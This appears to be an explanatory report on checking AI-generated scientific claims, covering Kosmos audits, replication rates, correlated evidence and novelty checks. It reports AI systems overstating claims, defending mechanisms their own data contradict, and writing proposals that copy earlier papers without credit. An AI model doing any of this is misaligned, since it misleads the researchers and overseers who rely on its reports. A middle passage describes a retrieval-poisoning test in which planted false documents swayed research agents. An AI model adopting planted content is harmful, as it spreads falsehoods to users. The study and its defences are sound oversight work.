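In a refuted example, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 per cent of a class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in the warm ones. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation that could help preserve the membranes. The expert objected that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 per cent, and that such a small change might not affect the membranes. "Refuted" here means the evidence was insufficient, not that anyone had shown the idea to be false.

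Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. That fits the membrane example, where the difference may be real but too small to matter. Their evaluators also found that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims, which would produce both smoothing and bad inferences.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) reports an outside audit of three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology. For each hypothesis, the audit tested whether the genes Kosmos had chosen predicted the outcome better than genes picked at random.

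The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before radiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that Kosmos built this hypothesis from known biology, since damage signals activate p53. But across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction, and 76 per cent of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" would be fairer, because with four cell lines even a perfect correlation would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

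The second hypothesis named two genes, one of which did no better than a typical random gene. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response across 16 cell lines, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. The researchers count this as a well-supported discovery, but they tested it on the same data Kosmos had used to find it. If Kosmos had thousands of genes to choose from, dozens would have looked that good by chance, so CDO1 needs testing on new data.

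The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict the return of prostate cancer. The set ranked patients better than 98 per cent of random gene sets did, but its estimated effect on risk was not unusually large, and they judged the hypothesis uncertain. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but the comparison with random genes is easy to run and can show that a result is weak even when the proposed mechanism is plausible.

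Kosmos has changed a great deal since these audits. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) explain that they rebuilt it as an agent that works by writing code, and they call the earlier version "Legacy Kosmos". They give no new accuracy figures for its statements. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, cites work by Eulig in which research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict. It also finds that the evidence on unreliable agent reports comes almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge, and that any validation was done on whole papers. Its own claim-by-claim check covers numbers, so there is still little evidence to compare with the audit results for those 19 synthesis statements.

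### How errors compound

A chain is sound only if every part of it is. If each of two links has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the step that joins them has an 80 per cent chance of being valid, the chance that the whole chain is sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent. Longer chains are worse:

| Links | Joining steps | Chance that the whole chain is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 65% |
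| 3 | 2 | 47% |
| 4 | 3 | 34% |

Based on the Kosmos figures for literature and synthesis, a chain of two links would be sound 39 per cent of the time. The uncertainty in the synthesis figure alone gives a range of 24 to 52 per cent. This estimate is only illustrative, because not all 19 synthesis statements joined two papers.

Mitchener and colleagues say that an average Kosmos discovery narrative has 25 claims. At 79.4 per cent accuracy, about five would be wrong. Some errors could ruin the discovery and others might not, so an overseer should first identify the claims that the conclusion depends on.

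None of these percentages is the chance that the final claim is true. A claim can be true by luck even when the chain of reasoning behind it is unsound, and a sound chain can still miss an opposing effect, as with indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two links are independent. They may not be if the same program extracted both links or the same laboratory published both findings. For a single chain, this makes little difference. Two 90 per cent links are both right 90 per cent of the time if they always fail together, and 80 per cent of the time if they never do. After the joining step, the chance that the whole chain is right is between 64 and 72 per cent.

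Independence matters much more when several chains support the same conclusion, as with the eleven connections between magnesium and migraine. If three independent chains each have a 65 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is. If all three share a link that has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, this falls to 88 per cent, and adding more chains through that link cannot raise it above 90 per cent. If the chains are either all sound or all unsound, the chance remains 65 per cent.

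In an extreme case from Preiss and Stevenson's rediscovery tests, their system was allowed two linking terms and found nine routes between schizophrenia and the enzyme calcium-independent phospholipase A2, all through parathyroid hormone. The researchers thought all nine worth considering because the hormone raises calcium in the blood. That is an odd argument for an enzyme described as calcium-independent, and if it is wrong, all nine routes fail. An overseer can count the independent support for a claim by listing the papers behind each route and crossing out any route that depends on a paper already used.

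Searching for new connections also raises the share of errors. Connections that follow from correct links have often been published already, but those that follow from misread links usually haven't, because they aren't real. Suppose 10 per cent of a program's links are wrong. If half of the connections from correct links are already in print, and none of those from wrong links are, then 18 per cent of the connections that look new come from wrong links. An error rate measured on ordinary sentences is therefore likely to be too low for the links behind a novel claim, and a tester should measure it on those links instead.

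## Allowing for findings that do not replicate

If fish oil does not lower blood viscosity, a faithful summary of the trials that reported a reduction repeats their mistake. An overseer therefore also has to ask whether the cited findings are right. Several large replication projects now provide rough odds that they are.

### What the large replication projects found

In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result in 39 per cent of them, according to The New York Times (2026).

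Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, did the same for experiments on cells and animals. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out methods or their authors did not share data and materials. For 97 positive effects with numerical results, 43 per cent of the replications gave a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would seldom produce) in the same direction, compared with about 87 per cent expected if the replications were consistent with the originals. The median effect was 85 per cent smaller in the replications than in the originals.

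The newest large project covers business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications used large samples, giving the median replication a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. By the same definition of success, 55 per cent of the claims replicated, or 49 per cent if each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

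### Why no single rate fits every claim

Replication rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In the cancer project, 79 per cent of positive effects went in the same direction when repeated, but chance alone would give 50 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's margin of error, and only 3 per cent of the replications found an effect at least as large as the original. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, which is not an independent test. *Evaluation of replication success*, a reanalysis of the cancer project, notes that researchers have not agreed on a best definition.

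The right definition of replication for a cross-literature claim depends on what the argument requires. If fish oil only has to thin the blood at all, a replication that finds an effect in the same direction is enough. If it has to thin the blood enough to relieve symptoms, the shrinking of effect sizes in replications matters more than the headline replication rate.

Replication rates also vary within a field. In psychology, the early project found a rate of 39 per cent and the 2026 project found 49 per cent, while Errington and colleagues cite 64 per cent across 307 replications. The projects chose their studies differently. Differences between fields are harder to establish. In the 2026 results, economics had the lowest rate (42.5 per cent) and education the highest (63.1 per cent), but the education figure comes from only 13 papers and the whole spread could easily be due to chance.

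None of these samples represents science as a whole. Tyner and colleagues had 1,500 eligible papers and completed replications for the 164 that somebody was able and willing to repeat. They also tested only positive claims. In the cancer project, 80 per cent of reports of no effect held up, compared with 40 per cent of positive ones, by a criterion that combined several definitions of successful replication.

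Many results in medicine have never been retested. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review of 158 critical-care practices, which found attempts to reproduce the results for only 66. Of those attempts, 56 per cent disagreed with the original. A Brazilian project, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, chose experiments by laboratory method rather than fame. AcademicJobs' *Understanding the Scope of Reproducibility Issues in Brazilian Biomedical Labs* gives the project's success rates as 15 to 45 per cent, depending on the criterion.

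An overseer should therefore start from the rate found by the project closest to the claim and allow a wide margin around it. Forty to fifty per cent seems a reasonable starting point for a positive result from a single study, though none of these projects closely resembles a trial of fish oil and blood viscosity. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second team may have changed something that matters or missed a real effect.

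It would be better to have the odds that each paper will replicate. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the 2026 project partly because it hoped AI could estimate them. The New York Times reports that human experts guessed the outcome correctly for about three-quarters of 132 replications, but the AI predictions were not reliable. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three systems that failed to separate replicable claims from the rest. The programme began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence about what current models could do.

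### Claims with support from independent groups

Replication projects repeat a few hundred studies at most. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They compared these claims with results from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed many types of cell to thousands of compounds and measured gene activity. A claim counted as replicated if the combined result from these experiments had the same direction.

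The most useful comparison covers the 21,181 effects that the robots found consistently across conditions. Claims with little support in the literature, nearly all from a single paper, matched the robots' results 60 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent by chance. If wrong claims match by luck half the time, only about 20 per cent of these claims were informative (20 per cent right, plus half of the other 80, gives 60). By the same reasoning, the figure is about 45 per cent (interval 22 to 74 per cent) for the best-supported claims, which had about seven confirming papers each. Errors in the robots' data would make the literature look worse than it is.

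Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims supported by several papers and measured how much those papers overlapped. For each pair of papers, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors, and did the same for methods and cited references. They also measured centralization by applying the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to the number of papers each author had written on the claim.

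The odds of a match were 6.3 times as high for the claims with the most independent authors as for those with the least independent (95 per cent interval 4.1 to 9.8), which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 86 per cent. Independent methods had about the same effect, and independent references had a slightly smaller one. The odds for the most centralized claims were about a third of those for the least centralized. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralized community was about as likely to match as a claim from a single paper, so a long list of citations can add very little evidence.

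These measures tend to be correlated. When Danchev and colleagues put them all in one model, centralization and the amount of support accounted for most of the difference. The study is also observational, and strong effects may attract more independent groups. The researchers adjusted for how much each effect varied in the robots' experiments, which partly addresses this objection.

### Predicting which extracted claims are robust

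The drug claims came from a curated database, but an AI system usually has to extract claims itself. Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, used two programs to extract claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another. About 95 per cent of the claims from GeneWays were correct readings of the text, compared with 25 per cent from Literome, which covered many more genes. The researchers again checked the claims against the robots' results. Across all claims, the literature and the experiments had almost no correlation. A correlation appeared only for claims that many papers had made.

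They trained models to predict first whether a claimed effect exists, and then whether its published direction is right. The scores below use the same ranking measure as Tyagin and Safro's tests, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Prediction | GeneWays | Literome |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| The published direction is right, if the effect exists | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The true direction, from all claims combined | 0.67 | 0.63 |

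For the last row, Belikov and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine all the claims about a pair of genes, giving more weight to claims to which their model gave a higher probability of being right. The method is much better at checking the direction of an effect than at telling whether there is one, which is unfortunate because an overseer usually needs to know that first.

The best predictor of a correct direction was the size of the surrounding cluster of published interactions, perhaps because known neighbouring interactions limit the possible answers. Claims were also more likely to be correct if several separate research communities had studied them over many years, and less likely if one community dominated. Journal prestige did not help, but Danchev and colleagues found more matches for claims in prominent journals. The evidence is therefore mixed, and an overseer should probably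 give prestige little weight.

### When ten papers are one piece of evidence

Ten papers can report a result that only one experiment produced. Some may analyse the same trial, and others may come from one laboratory that makes the same measurement error each time. Others may only mention the finding in their introductions and cite the first paper, which a poorly designed program will count as new support. To avoid this, Belikov and colleagues kept only claims from abstracts, which made up only about a third of GeneWays' claims.

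Errors in reading can multiply in the same way. Literome extracted 150 claims that the gene TP53 acts on another gene, CDKN1A. An expert judged all 150 incorrect or ambiguous, so the researchers removed them. A system that ranked claims by the number of supporting papers would have put the TP53 claim near the top.

In the drug-gene data, two findings on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time if their papers shared an author and 88.9 per cent of the time if they did not. Disagreement was therefore about ten times as common between independent teams, so an overseer learns less from agreement within one team than from agreement between teams.

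Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and a positive paper is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 9, and each independent positive paper doubles them.

| What the ten papers contain | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 1,024 | 99% |
| Three independent studies | 8 | 47% |
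| One study, reported ten times | 2 | 18% |

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If n studies of equal precision have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. Ten studies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would still be worth slightly less than two. Once a few papers from one group agree, reading more of them adds almost nothing.

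### Results that never reach print

Even findings from independent groups can mislead if journals publish mainly positive results. Tyner and colleagues collected every relevant outcome from a sample of 200 papers and estimated that 89.6 per cent were statistically significant. Such a high share is hard to explain without selection, particularly where studies are small. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker's *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that linked psychological traits to brain measurements. It found that the typical study was far too small and had no preregistered plan, but still reported a positive result.

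Selective reporting makes a positive result weaker evidence. Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16. If the researchers measure viscosity in five ways and report whichever gives a significant result, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 23 per cent (assuming independent errors). They will almost always get a significant result if the effect is real, so the multiplier falls to about 4.

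Choices in analysis have a similar effect. Researchers on the 2026 project gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five teams, who analysed it with their own methods. The New York Times reports that all the teams got roughly the original result in only about 57 per cent of cases.

### Retracted and fabricated papers

When a journal retracts a paper, copies may remain in document collections and in a model's training data, and the papers that cited it don't change. An overseer should check every important source, and the earlier papers it relies on, against a current list of retractions. A retraction removes evidence for a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. If a paper was retracted because its data were invented, the same authors' other papers need a closer look too.

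Undetected fabricated papers are harder to deal with. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, can sell similar articles to authors who have never met, so a check for shared authors would count the articles as independent support. Reused images, copied passages and data that look too regular are better clues.

In July 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested what happens when an AI research agent finds a false document (*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, 2026). For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model invent a false conclusion and write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or posts. They kept only the documents that five models with web search all judged misleading, which left 5,933. They then added some of these to the documents the agents could retrieve, without changing the agents' instructions.

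The main test used two open-source agent systems, each with three models. Without the false documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one false document, an average of 54.7 per cent did. The average was 61.0 per cent with three and 58.3 per cent with five, so the agents apparently needed little corroboration. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports with one false document and 54 per cent with three.

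Documents written like scientific papers were the most persuasive. They misled the open-source agents 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for social media posts. Timing had a larger effect. A false document succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time when supplied at the start of the research and 85.5 per cent of the time when supplied just before the agent wrote its report. Agents that received the document early probably had a chance to find better evidence afterwards, so an overseer should be especially careful with sources that a system added late.

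Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the open-source systems. They told the agent to treat everything as unverified until it found independent support, and had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Together, the defences reduced the adoption rate from 60–76 per cent to 15–62 per cent, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, which may explain why it missed so much. A check on a crucial source should therefore use a different collection.

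The 54.7 per cent figure is not the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers placed the false documents where the agents would look. But they kept only documents that other models could recognise as misleading when asked directly, so more careful forgeries might mislead the agents more often.

### Carrying source reliability into the final judgement

An overseer can turn all this into a probability by grouping the cited papers by the evidence behind them and updating once for each group. To do this, the overseer must know where every finding came from, which is one reason to demand the "complete provenance" that King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, wants from AI systems that do science.

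Suppose a synthesis cites ten papers for the claim that fish oil lowers blood viscosity. The overseer finds that four report the same trial and two are reviews that cite it. Three come from a second laboratory and describe one group of volunteers. Its journal has retracted the tenth paper, so the claim rests on two independent studies.

Based on the replication projects, the overseer starts by giving a claim with one positive study a 45 per cent chance of being true. This treats the chance of replicating as the chance of being true, which is only roughly right. After allowing for selective reporting, the overseer judges that a study like the second one would report a fall 75 per cent of the time if the effect is real and 25 per cent of the time if it is not. The second study therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3.

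| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (four papers) | starting point | 0.82 | 45% |
| Two reviews that cite it | 1 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Retracted paper | 1 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Second laboratory (three papers) | 3 | 2.45 | 71% |

If the overseer had counted all ten papers as independent, the probability would have been above 99.99 per cent. The starting probability is a guess, so it is worth trying others. Starting at 30 per cent gives 56 per cent, and starting at 60 per cent gives 82 per cent. If a search then turned up an equally good trial that found no fall in viscosity, that result would divide the odds by 3 and lower the probability from 71 per cent to 45 per cent.

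The 71 per cent then replaces the 90 per cent assumed for each link in the earlier calculation of how errors compound along a chain. Suppose the other link, that Raynaud's patients have viscous blood, rests on a single study and so has a 45 per cent chance of being true, while the joining step still has an 80 per cent chance of being valid. The whole chain then has a 26 per cent chance of being sound. One more positive study of fish oil, of the same quality, would raise this to 32 per cent, but a second positive study of Raynaud's patients would raise it to 40 per cent, so the overseer should look for that first.

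## Checking that a connection is new

A claim that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's may have accurate citations and follow from reliable findings without being new. It is new only if no earlier paper has made it, including the papers that the overseer has not read.

Showing that a connection is new would require reading the whole literature, because a single earlier paper is enough to show that it isn't. That paper may not use any of the expected words. For example, a report that eicosapentaenoic acid relieves digital vasospasm would contain Swanson's whole idea without mentioning "fish oil" or "Raynaud's", since the acid is a main component of fish oil and the spasm is what happens in Raynaud's. The connection could also appear in a Japanese paper, in a patent, or in the discussion section of a paper about something else, where a search of titles and abstracts would miss it.

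A search that finds nothing is still some evidence. Let p be the chance, before searching, that someone has already published the connection, and r the chance that the search would find such a paper. After an empty search, the chance that the connection is already in print is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a published paper already makes the connection. If the search would find such a paper 80 per cent of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to 17 per cent. If the search would find it only 40 per cent of the time, the chance is still 38 per cent. Nobody knows how often searches find existing papers across the literature as a whole, because measuring this would require a list of the papers that searches miss. A second search with the same vocabulary will mostly miss the same papers.

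Automated checks for novelty can be lax. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research agent called CoI-Agent counts an idea as new if its search returns no papers.

### Kostoff's objection

The argument about novelty in literature-based discovery predates language models. In the 2000s, Ronald Kostoff, then at the US Office of Naval Research, objected that many of the field's reported discoveries were already known.

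The field's methods make it quite likely that a supposedly new connection is already known. A system typically treats a pair of concepts as new if they have never shared an abstract or an extracted relation, but specialists may know of connections that the database doesn't record. The hand check by Pyysalo and colleagues and the answer key of Henry and McInnes both turned up many supposedly new pairs that specialists already knew or that had already appeared together in print.

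One fair reply is that Swanson and Smalheiser never promised that an idea would be new, since their conditions concern two groups of papers that do not cite each other. Another is that a connection published once, in an obscure place, is still useful to the researchers who missed it. But this reply replaces "this is new" with "you probably haven't seen this", a weaker claim that is much easier to check because the overseer only has to ask a few specialists.

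An earlier publication of the same connection makes a claim less novel, but it is often evidence that the claim is true if the earlier researchers reached the connection independently. The overseer can therefore use one search to help assess both novelty and truth.

### Degrees of novelty

Most claims are only partly new. How much is new depends on what has already been published, as these invented cases for the fish oil claim show.

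| Already in print | What the claim adds |
|---|---|
| A trial of fish oil in Raynaud's patients | Nothing, or a new way of measuring the result |
| A suggestion that fish oil might help, with no reasons | The evidence and the mechanism |
| A trial of fish oil in another disease that involves viscous blood | The application to Raynaud's |
| Separate papers on fish oil and viscosity, and on viscosity and Raynaud's | The connection itself |

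Two people can agree about all the earlier papers and still disagree about whether an idea is new. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, when two of them sorted 51 research ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had trouble with the middle category, and sometimes relied on their own knowledge because the papers supplied with an idea were not enough.

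They then dropped the middle category and based their judgments only on the supplied papers. They also wrote down a definition, under which an idea is novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies them in a new field. Agreement rose only to 0.68. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one of the two had overlooked a detail in a paper.

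The definition is also easy to meet. A proposal to test fish oil in Raynaud's patients would count as novel even if an earlier trial had already tested it, as long as the new trial measured the outcome differently. An overseer who wants to know whether anyone has tried the treatment would not call the proposal new. It is therefore better to ask which part of a claim is new than whether the claim as a whole is new.

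### Experts who look for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of the documents on the experts' own topics, and the other 14 were showcase examples that earlier projects had published.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

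The source authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24 per cent), seven as direct copies and five as heavy borrowing. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors for another six documents, and counting these raises the figure to 36 per cent. The published counts imply that the authors who replied rejected 6 of 18 accusations by lowering the score to 2 or 3. If a third of the six unverified cases were also wrong, the total would be about 32 per cent. Even the confirmed figure could be somewhat high, because researchers may be too ready to recognise their own ideas in other people's work.

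In one of the clearest cases, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" matched, step by step, an existing paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty. The proposal called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", so a keyword search for "resonance" would not have found the paper.

That proposal came from a study by Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human-written ones. Si and colleagues published four of the AI proposals as examples. Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave one of these a 5 and another a 4, and the source authors confirmed both.

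The instructions probably explain much of the difference. A reviewer who scores novelty compares the proposal with the papers they remember, so it looks more original if they have forgotten or never read a similar one. An expert asked to find a source has to translate the proposal's unfamiliar terms into standard ones and search for those. The expert's answer is also easier to check, because anyone can compare the named paper with the proposal.

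Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that the same instruction may have led experts to see copying where there was only resemblance. Asking the source authors partly corrects for this. More importantly, the experts did not examine any human-written proposals with the same suspicion. The study shows that ordinary novelty reviews miss a lot of borrowing, but without that comparison it can't show that AI systems borrow more than people do.

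### Why software missed the copying

Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers, and tested whether software could detect the copying.

| What the checker had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51% | 69% |
| The proposal only | 1% | 33% |

The models usually recognised a copy when given both documents, but they often failed to find the source. Gupta and Pruthi also tested the plagiarism service Turnitin and the literature search system OpenScholar on 36 copies, and neither detected any. GPT-4o's score without search may overstate its ability to detect copies, because it had disguised them itself.

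All 480 test items were copies, so a checker that flagged everything as a copy would have scored 100 per cent. A useful test also needs new ideas, to see how many the checker wrongly flags.

Better search can reduce the first problem. Shahid and colleagues combine keyword queries with a search that uses the full text of the idea, which can match a passage that shares few exact terms. They keep the 100 most similar papers, and a language model picks the ten closest in purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field. The quality of the search limits the novelty check, because the judge never sees a paper that the search missed.

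### How ClaimNov works

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced ClaimNov, a five-step method that breaks a research proposal into claims and looks for earlier versions of each.

1. A small language model extracts up to four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in a reference pool.
2. For each claim, the program retrieves between 10 and 40 of the most similar claims of the same type, with at most one from each paper.
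3. The small model rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). The program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The program averages the ratings for each claim, giving the best match a weight of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. It then combines the claims into a novelty score for the proposal, with weights of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources.
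5. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, their matches and the matching abstracts. It decides whether one paper already has the same core problem and the same core approach, and names that paper if so.

As a short example, suppose a proposal has two claims with only three matches each. The result claim is that fish oil reduces Raynaud's attacks. Its matches are rated 3, 2 and 1, which become 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on the new scale, so its coverage is (0.5 + 0.125 + 0) / 1.75, or 0.36. The method claim is a standard way of measuring blood viscosity. Its matches are rated 5, 4 and 4, so its coverage is 0.89. The weighted average of the two coverages is 0.57, so the novelty score is 0.43.

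That makes the proposal look more old than new, although its main claim has no close match. The last step is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, because the stronger model can identify the measuring method as the only old part. When Liu and colleagues replaced the claims with the eight most similar abstracts, the share of good ideas that the same model wrongly rejected rose from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent.

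### The audit of seven other checks

Liu and colleagues built four sets of proposals, 1,060 in all, to test ClaimNov and seven other checks.

- *Disguised papers.* They took 100 conference papers posted after March 2026, later than the training cutoff of the judging model, and had a model rewrite each one as a proposal in four ways. The mildest version changed "we did" to "we propose", and the most thorough started from a different problem and removed the names and numbers. Each proposal came with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. After the researchers dropped five papers whose pools were too small, 380 disguises remained.
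- *Later-realized ideas.* A model generated 3,000 ideas from recent papers. Liu and colleagues used 400 that had at least one contribution in papers published afterwards and none in the pool of earlier papers, according to another model. A check should let these through.
- *Disputed claims.* These were 160 conference submissions in which a reviewer had objected that a particular contribution already existed.
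- *Hybrids.* These were 100 of the later-realized ideas, each with one contribution from an existing paper added.

This table gives the results for the first two sets. The middle column is the share of disguised papers that a check still rejected after the researchers removed the original, which left nothing in the pool to justify a rejection.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected with the original removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
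|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter from Si and colleagues rejected every disguised paper, but its perfect score in the first column means little because it also rejected nearly everything else. AutoResearchClaw compares words, so it caught most of the mildest disguises and none of the others. The results are a little unfair to ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI Scientist v2, because they had no pass-or-fail rule of their own and the auditors had to add one. With the best possible threshold, ScholarEval would have caught 94 per cent of the disguised papers, but it would also have rejected 29.5 per cent of the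 later-realized ideas.

How well a check performs also depends on the model and papers it uses. Gupta and Pruthi report that Si and colleagues' filter removed only about 1 per cent of proposals when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a live search. In the audit, with a newer model and a pool of closely related papers, it rejected almost all proposals. An overseer should therefore test the exact set-up in use rather than rely on a published score for a check with the same name.

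ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did not differ significantly on whole proposals. ClaimNov did better on the hybrids, keeping 91 of 100 against CoI-Agent's 76. It was less good at identifying the earlier work, ranking the source of the added contribution first in only 25 of the 100 hybrids, while a plain word search did so in 74. ClaimNov and the word search work well together, with the search used to find the precedent and ClaimNov to assess whether it matters.

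### Sources outside the pool

The 97 per cent figure comes from tests in which the researchers put the original paper among at most 19 others. It measures how well ClaimNov recognises a source it has been given, not whether a search of the whole literature would find that source. Finding the source was the main difficulty in Gupta and Pruthi's tests.

When Liu and colleagues modestly enlarged the pools, to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most thorough disguises, down from 35. The same model wrote the disguises and made the final judgement, which could have raised or lowered the scores.

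More seriously, ClaimNov often fails to reject unoriginal ideas that nobody disguised on purpose. Another model had judged that 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas were already in an earlier paper. Liu and colleagues report ClaimNov's verdicts on 407 of these, of which it rejected only 18 per cent. Some of the other model's matches were wrong, so they had people check a sample of 15. The checkers agreed that nine of the ideas had already been done, and ClaimNov had rejected one of those nine.

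People also checked 45 of the later-realized ideas, choosing some of them because other checks had raised doubts. They judged 17 to be already in the pool, and ClaimNov had rejected none of those. Its false-alarm rate is therefore low partly because it rarely rejects anything except a close copy of a single paper. Only one person judged each idea, and the samples are small, but an overseer will probably meet undisguised overlaps more often than deliberately disguised ones.

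The formula for an empty search shows how much the check's catch rate matters. Suppose 24 per cent of a system's claims are already in print, as in Gupta and Pruthi's sample, and ignore the few new claims that a check wrongly rejects. If the check catches 97 per cent of the old claims, about 1 per cent of those that pass are old. If it catches 51 per cent, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with a search engine, 13 per cent of those that pass are old. If it catches one in 26, as ClaimNov did across the two hand-checked samples, the share is 23 per cent, so the overseer learns almost nothing from a claim passing the check.

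### The phage-tail case

A test of Google's AI Co-Scientist shows how much of an AI system's answer can already be published. The test used an unpublished result about phage tails from the laboratories of José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London.

Phages have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, that can build their own small heads but not tails. These islands appear in many bacterial species, and it was not clear how they had spread so widely, since a tail usually fits only some bacteria.

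In an interview reproduced in Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés and Costa say that before the test, Costa asked the system about a different open question. Its hypotheses looked good but would have taken months to test. Penadés suggested asking about the islands instead, because his team already had the answer and had not published it. According to the interviewer, the input included the research question and a little background, but none of the unpublished data.

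Co-Scientist ranked five hypotheses, and the top one was that the heads of these islands attach to tails from different phages, as the experiments had shown. Co-Scientist also suggested looking at the adapter and the connector, two proteins that the team had found determine which tails fit. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that AI can act as "a creative engine" as well as a computational tool.

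New Scientist reported in 2025 that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by the same team, which already contained a key part of the answer. The paper's title states that these islands steal phage tails to spread in nature. On this view, the system combined pieces it had been given rather than producing an entirely new idea.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how large the last step was. Published work had already described the theft of tails. The new part, which the system got right, was that taking tails from *different* phages explains the spread between species. Penadés says in the interview that his team took so long to reach this explanation because for years they had assumed that whatever left an infected cell was a complete particle with its tail attached. In fact, the cells release heads full of DNA, which pick up loose tails outside.

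Co-Scientist's answer did not include that mechanism. Penadés calls the output "just the final picture" and says that it lacked many of the new concepts in the team's paper. The system may not have been limited by the assumption that held the team back, so it could have proposed the right answer without identifying why it was surprising. That would still be useful to a laboratory, but working out the mechanism would be a much greater achievement.

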